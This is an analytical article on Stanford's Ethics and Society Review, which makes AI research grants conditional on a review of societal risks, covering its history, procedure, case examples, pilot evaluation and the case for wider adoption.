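# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review as a model for mandatory review of AI research grants

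## What the review is and why Stanford created it

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) is a Stanford University procedure for examining a research project's risks to society before the project is funded. Researchers who apply for certain grants attach a short ESR statement that names those risks and explains how they will reduce them. A panel, mostly of faculty members, reads the statement with the proposal and may ask for changes. The funder releases the grant only once the process is complete. In 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) became the first funder to make its grants conditional on the review.

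The review is mandatory only for researchers who want money from a participating program. No law requires it, and a professor who pays for the same project with a federal grant or a company's gift does not have to go through it. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the process by the people who designed it, explains that the panel made recommendations and the funder kept the final decision on each grant.

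### What existing ethics review leaves out

In the United States, research ethics review usually means review by an Institutional Review Board (IRB), a committee that checks studies for risks to their participants. IRBs work under a federal regulation, the Common Rule, whose principles go back to the Belmont Report of 1979. The system centers on the individual participant because the report was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, in which government doctors withheld treatment from Black men for decades.

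Most AI research falls outside this system because of how the regulation defines a human subject. The online edition, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects*, defines one as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. A team that trains a model on satellite images usually has no such person in its study. Bernstein and colleagues report that IRBs like Stanford's do not review research about an algorithm because they regard it as having no human subjects.

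When research does involve human participants, under Section 46.111 an IRB should not consider the "possible long-range effects" of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, when it assesses risk. David Magnus, a Stanford biomedical ethicist and one of the ESR's founders, gave an example of the result in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robotic devices had thought carefully about every risk to its research participants but had not considered the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

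Rothstein, Zimmerer and colleagues, who compared the ethics review of biomedical research in 22 countries for *Science* in 2024, say the exclusion's stated aim is to keep possible long-range risks from blocking beneficial research. They add that it could also be read as protecting participants, since it stops a board from letting large benefits to society outweigh harm to the people in the study. Still, the United States was the only country of the 22 to prohibit ethics committees from considering societal implications. Eight required committees to consider them and 13 permitted it, though in ten of those 13 the permission rests on broad wording and the absence of a ban. The survey could not establish how often committees in most countries use that permission.

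Rothstein and colleagues also doubt that American IRBs are the right bodies for the task, because institutions choose IRB members for other expertise and the extra work could overload the boards. A separate panel avoids these problems and needs no change in the law. The Common Rule's exclusion applies to IRBs, and section 46.112 expressly allows a university's officials to review and disapprove research that an IRB has approved.

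The table below compares the two reviews. It draws on a 2021 comparison by Bernstein and colleagues and on Stanford University's later instructions for applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*.

| | IRB | ESR |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | Risks to the people who take part in the research | Risks to a society, to groups within it and to the world |
| When the harm would occur | During the research | After the research, in wider use, commercial products or public policy |
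| Examples | Participants' privacy and pay | Privacy of later users; effects on wages and jobs |
| Trigger | Research with human subjects | An application to a participating funder |
| What must wait | Data collection and payments to participants | Release of the grant |
| Schedule | Regular deadlines, for instance monthly | The funder's grant cycle |
| Possible outcomes | Approval, return with comments, rarely rejection | Approval, return with comments, a request to talk, rarely rejection |
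| Afterwards | Researchers must amend the protocol if the design changes, and it expires after a fixed period | A yearly check as part of the grant report |

The ESR's outcomes look almost the same as an IRB's, but an ESR rejection is only advice to the funder, which may still pay for the project. Federally supported research covered by the Common Rule may not begin without IRB approval, and university officials cannot overrule a board that withholds it.

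### Where the idea came from

The ESR began with a failed grant application. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, recalled in the Humanities and Sciences interview that Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean of that school, had emailed about a rejected proposal they had both worked on. Satz remarked in the email that IRBs looked at risks to human subjects but not at risks to human society. The remark stayed with Bernstein, who eventually came up with the idea of making grant money depend on a review of ethical and societal effects. He took the idea to Margaret Levi, a political scientist with similar aims for the social sciences, who was then the director of Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences (CASBS). They pitched it to HAI's leaders, who put them in touch with Magnus.

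HAI was receptive. James Landay, its associate director, said in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) that the institute had intended since its founding to examine AI's effects on society at the start of research. Before the review, it could only tell people that the matter was important. The first application form, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020*, called the panel a "provisionally created" Ethics Review Board. The team later renamed it the Ethics and Society Review.

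Bernstein and colleagues credit an earlier model in industry, the Microsoft Research Ethics Review Program, which in their account considers the effects of research on communities and societies as well as on individuals. Microsoft Research's *Ethics Review Program & IRB* describes a narrower purpose. It presents an internal program, formed in 2013, that helps the company's teams protect the people who contribute to academic research and offers them questions about the potential impacts of using a given dataset. Stanford borrowed the broader view of who research might harm. Bernstein and his colleagues added the grant condition, which suited a university, and suggested that a company might use its control over intern or permanent positions in the same way.

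CASBS program director Betsy Rajala and consultant Quinn Waeiss coordinated much of the work. They and the four professors wrote the main published evaluation, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The principal evidence about the review therefore comes from the people who designed it and chaired its panel.

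The project's web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, lists funding from HAI, Stanford's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, the Public Interest Technology University Network and the US National Science Foundation, which the team later advised on its grantmaking. CASBS's *A Model for Reducing the Societal Harms of Research* (2022) adds the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which paid for work on expanding the ESR.

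### Why the team tied the review to funding

An AI project at Stanford can go from idea to publication without any ethics review, but it usually needs money. Bernstein and colleagues looked for a point at which a university has some influence over what its researchers do, and they chose funding, which they call a "rare moment of institutional leverage".

One reason to review research at the grant stage is that the team has not yet settled whose data to collect, which people to consult, what model to build or how to test it. If a panelist notices then that a planned dataset leaves out poorer patients, the researchers can change their recruitment plan. Two years later, they might have to collect the data again. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has required ethics statements with paper submissions. Bernstein and colleagues consider these statements worthwhile but point out that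 researchers write them after the research is over.

The other reason is that a condition on a grant also reaches applicants who would not seek ethics guidance on their own. Researchers already had checklists, drop-in consultations and reviews for AI products, but all of them were voluntary, and Bernstein and colleagues object that voluntary tools help only the people who choose to use them. The team made the same argument in a November 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation, which Stanford HAI (2024) published.

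Both arguments hold up, within limits. The condition removes self-selection among applicants to one funder, but researchers who dislike the review can apply elsewhere. Early review also takes place when researchers know least about what they will find. Levi acknowledged this difficulty in the 2021 interview and said the team was considering how to help researchers who discover new implications during their work. The yearly check in the table partly addresses this.

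The founders also saw an advantage in working outside federal regulation. Complex legal requirements shape much of what an IRB does, and Bernstein and colleagues worry that such requirements can produce "ethical window dressing" in place of ethical conduct. The ESR's organizers, by contrast, can rewrite their forms and procedures as they learn. Levi described the result as "more of a collaborative than a compliance model", while Bernstein, in the same interview, called it "a gate to funding". The two descriptions are hard to separate in practice, because a researcher who receives friendly advice from the panel also knows that the grant depends on the response.

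### Growth and present reach

The pilot started in spring 2020 and ran for a year. It covered 41 proposals that HAI wanted to fund. Six were for Hoffman-Yee grants, the institute's large awards to interdisciplinary teams, and 35 were for seed grants, smaller awards for early-stage ideas. By November 2024, according to the team's letter, the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals and worked with more than 250 researchers. The proposals represented over $67 million in research funds.

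Those totals reflect repeated reviews for the same funder more than expansion to new ones. The ESR reviewed about 120 proposals in the three and a half years after the first report, or roughly 35 a year, slightly fewer than in the pilot. In 2021 Stanford HAI reported that the team hoped to extend the review to other parts of the university, with sustainability and electoral research as possible fields. The project's web page refers to "participating programs" but identifies only HAI as a funding partner, and the 2024 letter mentions no other Stanford funder. CASBS administered the ESR at first, but by 2024 its staff belonged to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

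HAI's seed grants remain the clearest example of the requirement in practice. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, a call that closed in August 2026, offered about 25 awards of up to $75,000 each. Applicants had to devote the third page of their proposal to an ESR statement, as they had in Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants*. The 2026 call also lists the ESR's recommendations among HAI's selection criteria, along with novelty and intellectual merit. In 2020, HAI had told applicants that the panel was not meant to act as a filter. The newer wording makes the panel's recommendations a formal part of selection, though HAI does not specify how much weight they carry.

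Not all HAI funding goes through the ESR panel. Applicants to Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, due in May 2026, wrote an ethics statement of one to three paragraphs. The two institutions said they would review proposals for merit and alignment with the call, and did not mention the ESR. The larger grants, at up to $100,000, exceed an ordinary HAI seed grant. The subject matter is hardly less sensitive, since the organizers suggested projects on using AI to monitor sanctions evasion, terrorist threats and illicit nuclear activities. Such work could plausibly raise the concerns about surveillance and misuse that the ESR exists to examine, so the difference in treatment seems to depend on which program issued the call rather than how risky the research is.

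It is less clear whether the larger Hoffman-Yee grants still require ESR review. Winning teams receive up to $500,000 in the first year and can compete for up to $2 million more. The ESR reviewed all six Hoffman-Yee proposals in the pilot. In its call for applications, *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, Stanford HAI asked first-stage applicants about "risks and payoffs" but did not mention the ESR there or in the selection criteria for full proposals. However, it put the detailed requirements for full proposals in a separate document, so the call does not show whether the seven teams that shared $3.5 million in the 2026 round had to satisfy the panel first.

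## How a proposal goes through the review

Every applicant has to write an ESR statement. HAI first judges each proposal's scientific merit, and the ESR panel then reads only the proposals that HAI already wants to fund.

### Writing the statement

The statement is usually one page long. Stanford University instructs applicants to address each risk in three parts: the harm, a principle that researchers in the field should follow to reduce it, and a commitment that applies the principle to the applicants' own project. In an example from Stanford HAI's 2020 application form, the risk is that a new healthcare algorithm is biased against Black people, and the principle is that researchers should audit all such algorithms for their effects on under-represented groups. For the commitment, the applicants describe how they will collect the data for their audit.

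Applicants state the principle because they have to consider what happens when someone else builds on their work or a company copies it. A team can promise to audit its own model but cannot promise that a company will do the same. By stating the principle, the team at least proposes a standard for others.

Applicants also consider harm to the society that the research targets, to vulnerable groups within it, and to the rest of the world. A monitoring tool for American hospitals, for instance, could benefit most patients, work badly for one group, and help a foreign government track its citizens.

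In early rounds, applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which made the project look safer without changing it. Bernstein and colleagues then required applicants to propose a mitigation strategy and explain how they would carry it out. They kept the prompt short because of a constraint from HAI, and several researchers later complained that it was vague.

### From merit review to the panel

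Because merit review comes first, panelists do not spend time on proposals that HAI would turn down anyway, but unsuccessful applicants write a statement and get no comments from the panel. The arrangement also required HAI to leave time for the review, estimate how many proposals to expect, and let the ESR contact applicants before they had official news of their grant.

In a letter published by Stanford HAI (2024), the ESR team suggested adding one or two reviewers to the National Science Foundation's existing merit panels as an alternative to a separate panel. Adding reviewers might take less time than setting up a new process.

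At Stanford, at least two panelists read each proposal. One represents its broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and the other brings a different perspective. According to the project's web page, the 2021–22 panel consisted of seven Stanford faculty members, from fields including sociology, history, philosophy and computer science, and two Stanford staff members. In September 2021, members of the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group, objected that people the research could affect had no part in the decisions. Bernstein and his colleagues had already called the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation.

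Each panelist rates the project from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and comments on its risks, the applicants' principles and how the research design applies them. Applicants see the comments but not the score, which the chairs use to choose cases for discussion and decide which teams must respond. Keeping the score private can leave applicants unsure how serious the panel thinks an issue is. One engineer told interviewers that the comments gave no real sense of this.

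Panelists first work separately and then meet to discuss the projects that worry them most. The designers added meetings to the written reviews so that people from different disciplines could learn from one another and agree on common standards. Panelists disagreed about how hard to press applicants, and at least one wanted to veto several projects. They also debated when weak research methods become an ethical problem, as they can in sociology, where a wrong conclusion may mislead policymakers.

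For larger numbers of proposals, Bernstein and colleagues considered asking staff, postdoctoral scholars or graduate students to sort them first. They estimated that this could cut the faculty's load by about half, because many projects pose no substantial risk.

### Answering the panel

Every team whose proposal reaches the panel receives the panelists' comments. If the level of concern is low, the chairs usually tell the team that they will recommend funding and that further discussion is optional. Other teams must reply, in what the ESR calls an iteration.

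The panelists' first comments are anonymous, and a faculty chair handles later correspondence, so that a critical review does not damage relations between colleagues. The chair passes the team's reply to the panelists, gathers their views and drafts a response. If email is not bringing the panelists and researchers closer to agreement, they meet. Stanford University says the feedback stage takes one to two weeks. The researchers' replies are added to the original statement as addenda, so any new commitments are at least recorded.

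The designers also considered replacing written replies with short meetings, which they thought might feel less antagonistic and less like an IRB, though meetings would take more of the panel's time. Practice seems to have moved partway toward meetings. In 2020, HAI told applicants to expect written feedback and a request for a response or a revised statement, while the later instructions mention written feedback or a conversation.

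The panel looks for reasonable mitigation, given the project's possible benefits. It does not ask researchers to remove every risk, which its founders consider impossible in many cases. If the team and the panel cannot agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. According to Stanford HAI's 2024 letter, when no feasible mitigation is enough, the ESR explains to the researchers why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, and then informs the funder. The letter gives no example of a project that ended this way, and the panel eventually supported every proposal in the pilot.

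### Three questions about an AI tutor

The most detailed published example is one of the large grants in the pilot. Six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology proposed new AI tutoring systems, which they would test online and in physical schools. Bernstein and colleagues report three questions from the panel and the team's answers.

Panelists asked whether schools might use the research to justify replacing teachers. The applicants had written that their tools would "force-multiply teachers" and would teach without one only where there was "no human option". The panel asked what in the design would make the system more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. The team cited research that put teachers among the workers AI is least likely to displace, and it committed to designing the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student.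 This commitment constrains the design, and anyone who examines the system can check whether the team kept it. But it does not bind schools that adopt the software later, and the published account does not explain how it would apply to students who use the system online.

The panel also asked whether the data the system learned from would reflect students of different backgrounds and how the team would recruit them, since a tutor built around well-off students might help only them. The team put a member who specializes in inclusive education for marginalized communities in charge of this work. It also promised to test whether the system's performance would transfer to diverse groups of students. A reviewer could later ask to see the results, but the account includes no target for how many students from each group would take part or how well the system had to work for them.

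Finally, the panel asked what the system would learn to maximize. If developers reward it for keeping students engaged over the long term, it may do best by concentrating on those who are easiest to retain. Suppose extra help would prevent 30 dropouts per 100 students in one group, but only 10 in a poorer group. If the system had limited help to give and was rewarded for the total number of students who stay, it would give all of that help to the first group.

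The researchers replied that solving this problem was an explicit goal of the project, and they committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout. That may have been an honest answer if nobody yet knew the solution, but it bound them less than their other commitments. They could have promised, for example, to report dropout rates separately for poorer students. The panel still found the answers specific enough and passed the proposal.

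*Broadening the Ethical Scope* (Levi, Bernstein and Waeiss, 2022), a later paper by the review's founders, uses a very similar project to explain what belongs in a statement. In that example, the researchers spot the retention problem themselves and bring in a collaborator to address it, whereas in the tutoring case the panel had to raise it.

### Commitments on surveillance and misuse

The panel was much less satisfied with a proposal from a team in medicine and electrical engineering to develop noninvasive stress sensing for the workplace. The applicants recognized that repressive governments or oppressive employers could use the technology for surveillance. They said they would take privacy and user agency seriously but offered no principle or design feature to prevent such use, so the panel asked for specifics.

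After meeting with one of the chairs, the team described how it would protect data but did not address what would happen once a company sold the technology. It then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy protections in its design and why they matter. The panel considered this promise and the conversations appropriate to the level of risk.

Members of the Data Ethics Club thought the researchers had not really responded to the concerns, and the criticism is largely fair. Anyone can check the promise by reading the papers, but it required no change to the design, and an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore a paragraph about privacy. The promise helps only if other engineers adopt the same protections.

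Advocacy seems more useful when the research changes too. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, led a pilot project on buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. She told Stanford HAI that panelists had worried about employers misusing the sensors, which her team had not thoroughly considered. The researchers clarified their safeguards, began looking at new ways to aggregate and anonymize data, and expanded the project to study how people do and do not want their information used. Panelists also encouraged them to speak up for ethics in their field, and Billington used her next talk to stress the need for privacy-preserving research.

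The panel had doubts about another pilot project, on remote sensing for sustainability, but did not require the applicants to reply. The applicants acknowledged that authoritarian states might use their models for mass surveillance, but argued that the added risk was small because such states could already collect the data they needed. They committed to working only on sustainability and to testing their models around the world, with a focus on Africa. Panelists objected that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious actors would prefer other datasets. The commitment to global testing was concrete, but the promise to work only on sustainability does not bind anyone else who obtains the models.

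A later project, which aimed to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, involved a more dangerous kind of dual use, meaning harmful use that the researchers do not intend. A model that helps chemists avoid a poisonous compound could also help someone find one. Examples in the ESR's instructions helped the applicants recognize this, and they committed to publicizing the tool's intended uses and monitoring how people used it. Panelists urged them to do more because the tool would appeal to malicious users.

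The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. They then returned to the ESR voluntarily, which led its team to develop a framework for reducing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported that the ESR had also received ad hoc requests for review from researchers with no grant at stake, which suggests that some researchers value the advice for its own sake. The toxicity project still lacked a complete answer, because monitoring works only while the developers control access to a model. Stanford HAI's letter does not specify which protections the team finally adopted.

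### What went wrong and what the team changed

Bernstein and colleagues found that 14 of the 35 seed-grant statements from the pilot discussed risks that belonged to the IRB, including participants' consent and data security. Panelists also raised such risks on six proposals. For example, one panelist on the stress-sensing project referred the team to prior work on giving participants their own results, which is an IRB matter because it concerns the people in the study rather than later users.

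HAI had contributed to this confusion in its 2020 form by telling applicants to consider the consent of the people who supplied their data. In its later instructions, Stanford tells applicants to leave out any risk that directly affects participants.

This clearer boundary avoids duplicate work, but some issues may go unreviewed. A project that trains a model on public social media posts may not need IRB approval, because the posts are not private information. If the applicants regard the people who wrote the posts as participants, they may also leave the use of the posts out of the ESR statement. Panelists have already questioned the use of public data in two pilot proposals.

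Panelists also struggled with their role. The designers wanted them to coach researchers, but academics are used to refereeing papers and tended to do the same here. Among the 35 seed grant proposals, they identified new risks in 26 but suggested specific mitigation strategies for only six and a possible collaborator for two. The later instructions call the ESR "a coach, not a reviewer", and the team spoke of coaching again in 2024. Yet the comments it described then were still mostly those of a referee, about whether the proposed mitigation was appropriate, which details were missing and what risks the applicants had overlooked.

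The most practical change came in the second year, when the instructions for applicants began to include a list of common risks, with a sample principle and commitment for each. The table summarizes the examples in Stanford's version.

| Risk | Example | Principle | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | Data for a well-being sensor include too few low-income people | Include the communities an algorithm is likely to affect in its training and evaluation | Recruit low-income people for both |
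| Diverse design and deployment | A school-choice algorithm neglects the views of families whom earlier systems disadvantaged | Consult the people whom the algorithm would affect | Add a researcher with relevant expertise; involve those families in the design |
| Dual use | Governments or employers use sensing technology for surveillance | Give control to the people being sensed | Keep all data on the user's device; promote this approach in papers and talks |
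| Harms to subgroups | Teachers lose their jobs to better educational software | Design tools to amplify teachers' abilities | Require teachers' input and oversight |

The last two rows closely resemble the stress-sensing and tutoring cases. The sample answer on surveillance is stronger than the promise the panel accepted in the pilot because it combines advocacy with a specific technical protection.

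Such examples can help people who have never done this exercise, as the toxicity project showed, but applicants can also copy them without much thought. Bernstein and colleagues worried that too much formal structure would make the process bureaucratic and too rigid for unusual projects. They also suspected that many researchers who wanted more guidance had not spent time on the existing materials.

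### After HAI releases the money

In 2021, Bernstein and colleagues were still arranging with HAI a yearly check on researchers' commitments. They wanted researchers to send a brief update on the issues in their original statement, so that the panel could see whether a project had changed enough to need further discussion.

It is unclear whether these checks ever began. In the 2024 letter, the team described the statement, the panel's feedback and the recommendation to the funder, but no review of projects under way. Stanford HAI's 2026 call for seed grants required a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, with no mention of ESR commitments. HAI may ask about them separately, for instance in its grant agreements.

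An annual check would come late for a seed grant, which lasts only one year. The final report is due 30 days after the project ends, when the researchers have probably collected their data and spent the money. A reviewer could then discover a broken promise but could no longer withhold the grant. HAI has more influence over Hoffman-Yee teams because they compete for further funding after their first year, and HAI could check whether they had kept their commitments before awarding it.

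## What the evaluation found and what it can show

Nearly all the published evidence about the ESR comes from its pilot year. Bernstein and colleagues recorded the panel's decisions, surveyed and interviewed researchers, and counted the kinds of risk applicants and panelists wrote about. The results suggest that researchers accepted the review and that it changed a few projects, but it is unclear how many would have changed without it.

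### The panel's decisions

The panel required a reply from all six teams applying for large grants and from 10 of the 35 seed-grant teams. Three of those ten had to reply more than once. The panel eventually recommended all 41 projects, which it judged to have appropriate plans for their risks.

A perfect approval rate is hard to interpret because the panel may have obtained good commitments from every team or may have set a low standard. Bernstein and colleagues do not say whether the researchers' replies satisfied the panelist who had wanted to veto several projects.

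The panel also did not always require a reply when it found a risk the applicants had missed. Panelists raised new risks for 8 of the 10 seed projects that had to reply and 18 of the 25 that did not. So 18 of the 26 teams that learned of a new risk were free to ignore it.

### The survey

Bernstein and colleagues sent a survey to the lead researcher on each of the 35 seed grants, and researchers from 23 projects responded. The published percentages are consistent with 26 responses, so researchers on a few projects apparently sent more than one. The survey did not cover the large grants, where every team had to respond to the panel.

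All respondents were willing to submit a project to the ESR again, but some would do so only if a funder required it. Among those who had not had to reply to the panel, 37% gave this condition, which is probably seven people, or about a quarter of the whole sample. Everyone who did have to reply said they would return voluntarily. That is encouraging because they had done the most work, but there were only a handful of them.

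Fifty-eight percent of respondents said the ESR had influenced the design of their project. The figure was 67% among those who had iterated with the ESR, but the sample was too small for the difference to mean much.

In the published version, Bernstein and colleagues give a 95% interval of 37 to 77% for the 58%. A survey this small can give a result far from the true share just because of who happened to take part. If the team repeated it many times with new groups of similar researchers, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true share. The result is therefore compatible with the review influencing anywhere from just over a third to about three-quarters of projects. The interval for willingness to return is 87 to 100%, so although all 26 people said they would return, up to about one in eight similar researchers might refuse.

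These intervals account only for chance, not for the 12 projects whose researchers never responded, perhaps because they were less interested in the subject. If the ESR influenced 58% of the projects whose researchers responded and none of the other 12, the share for all 35 would be about 38%. If it influenced all 12 as well, the share would be about 72%.

In the survey, 73% of respondents, including everyone who had iterated, also agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. This is weaker evidence of a benefit to society, since the researchers were guessing about events that had not happened, and a project can escape criticism because the public never hears about its effects.

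### What changed in the projects

Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers spoke to 16 researchers from 15 of the seed projects for 30 to 60 minutes each. Four could name a concrete change they had made because of the ESR, and two of those four described a significant change.

One of the two, an engineer, talked about making privacy the main research question, with buildings as one application. Bernstein and colleagues count this as a change in the project's guiding question, but the engineer was more tentative, saying that the team "might" do it and did not have answers yet. In the two smaller changes, one team changed how it worked with local experts, and another changed how it handled privacy and dual use.

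Six more interviewees said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's comments might have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected, a problem that reviewing projects at the grant stage is supposed to prevent.

Four out of 16 is 25%, less than half the survey's 58%. But adding the six people who expected an influence gives 10 out of 16, or 63%, so the two figures may be consistent if many survey respondents were also reporting an expectation. The 25% figure is the better guide to whether the ESR changes research, because those four people had to say what had changed, but the study does not compare their accounts with the projects' protocols or papers.

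The ESR more often affected how people thought. Eight interviewees said it raised issues that were new to them, and six others said it made them think further about issues they already knew. One psychologist, for example, discussed the ethical implications of the project's AI work with a colleague after realizing that some were unfamiliar. Few of the researchers had much experience with this kind of reflection. Ten said they engaged with research ethics often or increasingly, but when interviewers asked what they meant, only three people mentioned an issue outside the IRB's scope.

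One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology because it did not want to look careless in front of the panel. The panel influenced the team before its members had read anything, and a form that nobody reads might not have had the same effect.

### What researchers disliked

The most common request was for more guidance. Four interviewees wanted a more specific prompt, and others suggested a workshop, a training module or anonymized examples of good statements. One engineer found it very difficult to find flaws in the team's own project and would have preferred direct questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. The list of common risks that the ESR added in its second year partly meets this request.

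Some researchers also wanted the panel to take a clear position. One medical researcher said the hard part was deciding how important a concern was and whether the benefits outweighed it, and that the ESR had helped with neither. The engineer who could not tell how seriously the panel took an issue had a similar complaint. The ESR could have addressed this with little extra work by sharing the panelists' scores, although that might have made the process feel more like grading.

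The harshest account came from an engineer whose team had exchanged several messages with the panel. By the final reply, the exchange felt "like busy work" to the engineer, because the panel's questions were not going to change the research design. The engineer saw little difference between the ESR and an IRB, and worried that the process would make ethics feel like paperwork. This was one person's account, but only five of the 15 projects in the interviews had gone back and forth with the panel at all.

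The engineer felt that the panel wanted a response for its own sake, but an earth scientist had a much better experience. The panel had asked how a team studying sea levels would share its findings with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher replied that this was not done in the field, because being close to an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more. The panelists accepted the explanation. Their question shows the limits of a panel whose members may not know the field, but the researcher appreciated that they listened to the answer.

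No interviewee wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they did not have time for a more burdensome process, which limits how much training or discussion the ESR could add.

### Which risks people wrote about

Bernstein and colleagues also sorted the risks in the 35 seed-grant statements, and the new risks in panelists' comments, into 14 themes. One author read all of the material and another independently coded part of it. Their agreement was very high, averaging 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two people agree completely.

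The table gives the number of proposals for the main themes.

| Theme | Named by applicants | Added by panelists |
|---|---|---|
| Representativeness of data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for the IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Diverse design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | 7 | 11 |
| Tool or user error | 2 | 4 |

Researchers most often wrote about representativeness, meaning who was missing from their data or their intended users. Panelists most often added harms to particular groups, such as technical barriers that keep poorer people from using an AI system. These counts do not establish that panelists care more about inequality than researchers do, because the evaluation counted a panelist's concern only when the applicants had not already raised it. Eighteen statements discussed representativeness, which left 17 where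 panelists could add it, and they did so in six, or 35%. Harms to subgroups were missing from 28 statements, and panelists added them in 11, or 39%. The rates for diverse design and dual use are also close to a third. These percentages assume that panelists never raised a second problem under a theme the applicants had covered. The similar rates suggest that panelists mostly filled in whatever the applicants had left out.

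The study did not assess how serious the new issues were or whether researchers could do anything about them, so a new issue was not necessarily an important one. For example, the question about sea levels may well count as a new issue, even though the panel dropped it after the researcher's explanation.

The ESR team later published figures for a much larger group of more than 160 proposals in Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF’s Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), the November letter to the National Science Foundation. The team found bias in 80% of projects, motivated misuse in 61% and worsened inequities in 60%. It also found loss of privacy (45%), errors by the tool or model (34%), the exclusion of affected communities (26%) and user error (23%).

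These percentages describe what applicants and panelists discussed. Stanford HAI says the team coded each proposal together with the panel's comments, so a project can count toward the 80% because its data were badly skewed or because a panelist asked whether they might be. The instructions also affect the totals, because they list common risks and so encourage applicants to mention them.

The figures are also difficult to compare with those from the pilot. Privacy came up in no more than 5 of the 35 pilot proposals, or 14%, against 45% in the later count. The categories may not match, because the first study put much of the discussion of data privacy under matters for the IRB, but AI projects may also now involve more surveillance.

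Even a reliable trend would be weak evidence of whether the review works. If the ESR taught researchers to look for bias, more of them would write about it, so the percentage would rise even as the research improved. The team also codes the mitigation strategies in each proposal. Figures on those strategies, and on how many researchers carried them out, would be more useful, but the letter does not include them.

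The letter also says that the process influences researchers' future work, but it offers no new survey or follow-up as evidence. Stanford's web page for the project says the team is "always evaluating whether the ESR is helping", but it only includes results from the first year.

### Why these results cannot establish an effect

Every project that HAI wanted to fund went through the ESR, so the study has no comparison group. The team also did not ask researchers about their attitudes or plans before the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that other influences on researchers could explain the results. A few participants said they had applied for the grant because of the ESR. They were probably already inclined to think about ethics and to approve of an ethics review.

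Without a baseline, the evaluation could also miss an effect of the review. A team that knows a panel will read its proposal may choose a safer design from the start and later report that the review changed nothing.

The people who answered also had reasons to be positive. HAI had selected all of their projects for funding, and the interviewers told them a report would go to HAI's executive committee. The interviewers promised not to use names, but with only 35 projects, researchers might reasonably have worried that the details would identify them. The survey did not include applicants HAI had turned down.

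The founders evaluated their own panel and took some precautions. People from outside the ESR and HAI faculty conducted the interviews. The team asked panelists for permission to analyze their comments, and 14 agreed and one declined. Satz, who as a dean supervised some of the researchers and panelists, did not analyze the data. These steps reduced the pressure on participants. But authors coded the statements and comments themselves, and they describe all their analyses as exploratory, with no hypotheses registered in advance.

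The evaluation also doesn't show whether different panelists would make the same comments on a proposal. The high agreement on coding shows only that two authors sorted the comments in the same way. Bernstein and colleagues thought the pilot suggested that levels of concern would be similar, but they gave no figure and called for a study of agreement on specific types of risk. If different panelists would have passed some of the ten seed projects that had to iterate, those teams did extra work because of which panelists they were assigned.

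The study also did not measure whether the review prevented any harm. It could hardly have done so in early 2021, when some teams had barely started.

### A study that could settle whether the ESR changes research

The ESR could answer some of these questions with little work. It could give a sample of proposals to two separate panels and compare their comments, or check old statements against the papers that followed, starting with the stress-sensing team's promise about privacy. Checking the statements would show whether researchers keep their promises, but not whether they would have done the same without the ESR.

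To measure the effect of the panel's review, the ESR would need a randomized trial. All applicants could write a statement as they do now, and HAI could choose which proposals to fund. The chairs would then set aside any project that looked dangerous, such as one that could help someone design a toxic chemical, for the panel to review as usual. A lottery would send half of the remaining projects to the panel before the money was released, while the other half would receive their grants without comments.

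Two years later, assessors who did not know which projects had gone to the panel would compare each original proposal with the team's protocol, data and papers. They would look for specific changes, such as recruiting a group that the first plan had left out, reporting results separately for poorer users or restricting access to a risky model. This would measure the panel's effect. To measure the effect of the statement as well, HAI would need a third group that did not have to write one.

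The main obstacle is the number of projects the trial would need. Suppose a quarter of teams would make such a change without the panel and half would make one with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need nearly 60 projects in each group, which would take a little over three years at the ESR's usual rate of about 35 reviews a year. If the panel raised the share only from 25% to 35%, the trial would need about 330 projects in each group, which would take Stanford almost two decades. A trial able to detect a modest effect would therefore have to include several universities or a national funder.

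## Should other funders and universities require it?

Bernstein and colleagues wanted other institutions to adopt the review long before anyone could run such a trial. In 2021, they promised to share their applicant instructions, panelist rubrics and example cases with other universities. A university institute that awards its own grants could copy the ESR fairly safely, because researchers who disliked it could still apply elsewhere. A national agency would reach many more projects, but it would have to review thousands of proposals and could do more damage if it judged them badly.

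### Where to attach the requirement

To adopt the review, another university would need a funder willing to delay its grants and let outsiders influence them. Outside Stanford, *Ten simple rules for building and maintaining a responsible data science workflow*, a guide for researchers, cites the pilot as an example of early ethical reflection. But the team's 2024 letter, which Stanford HAI published, names no other university or company that had adopted the review, although an example would have strengthened the team's case.

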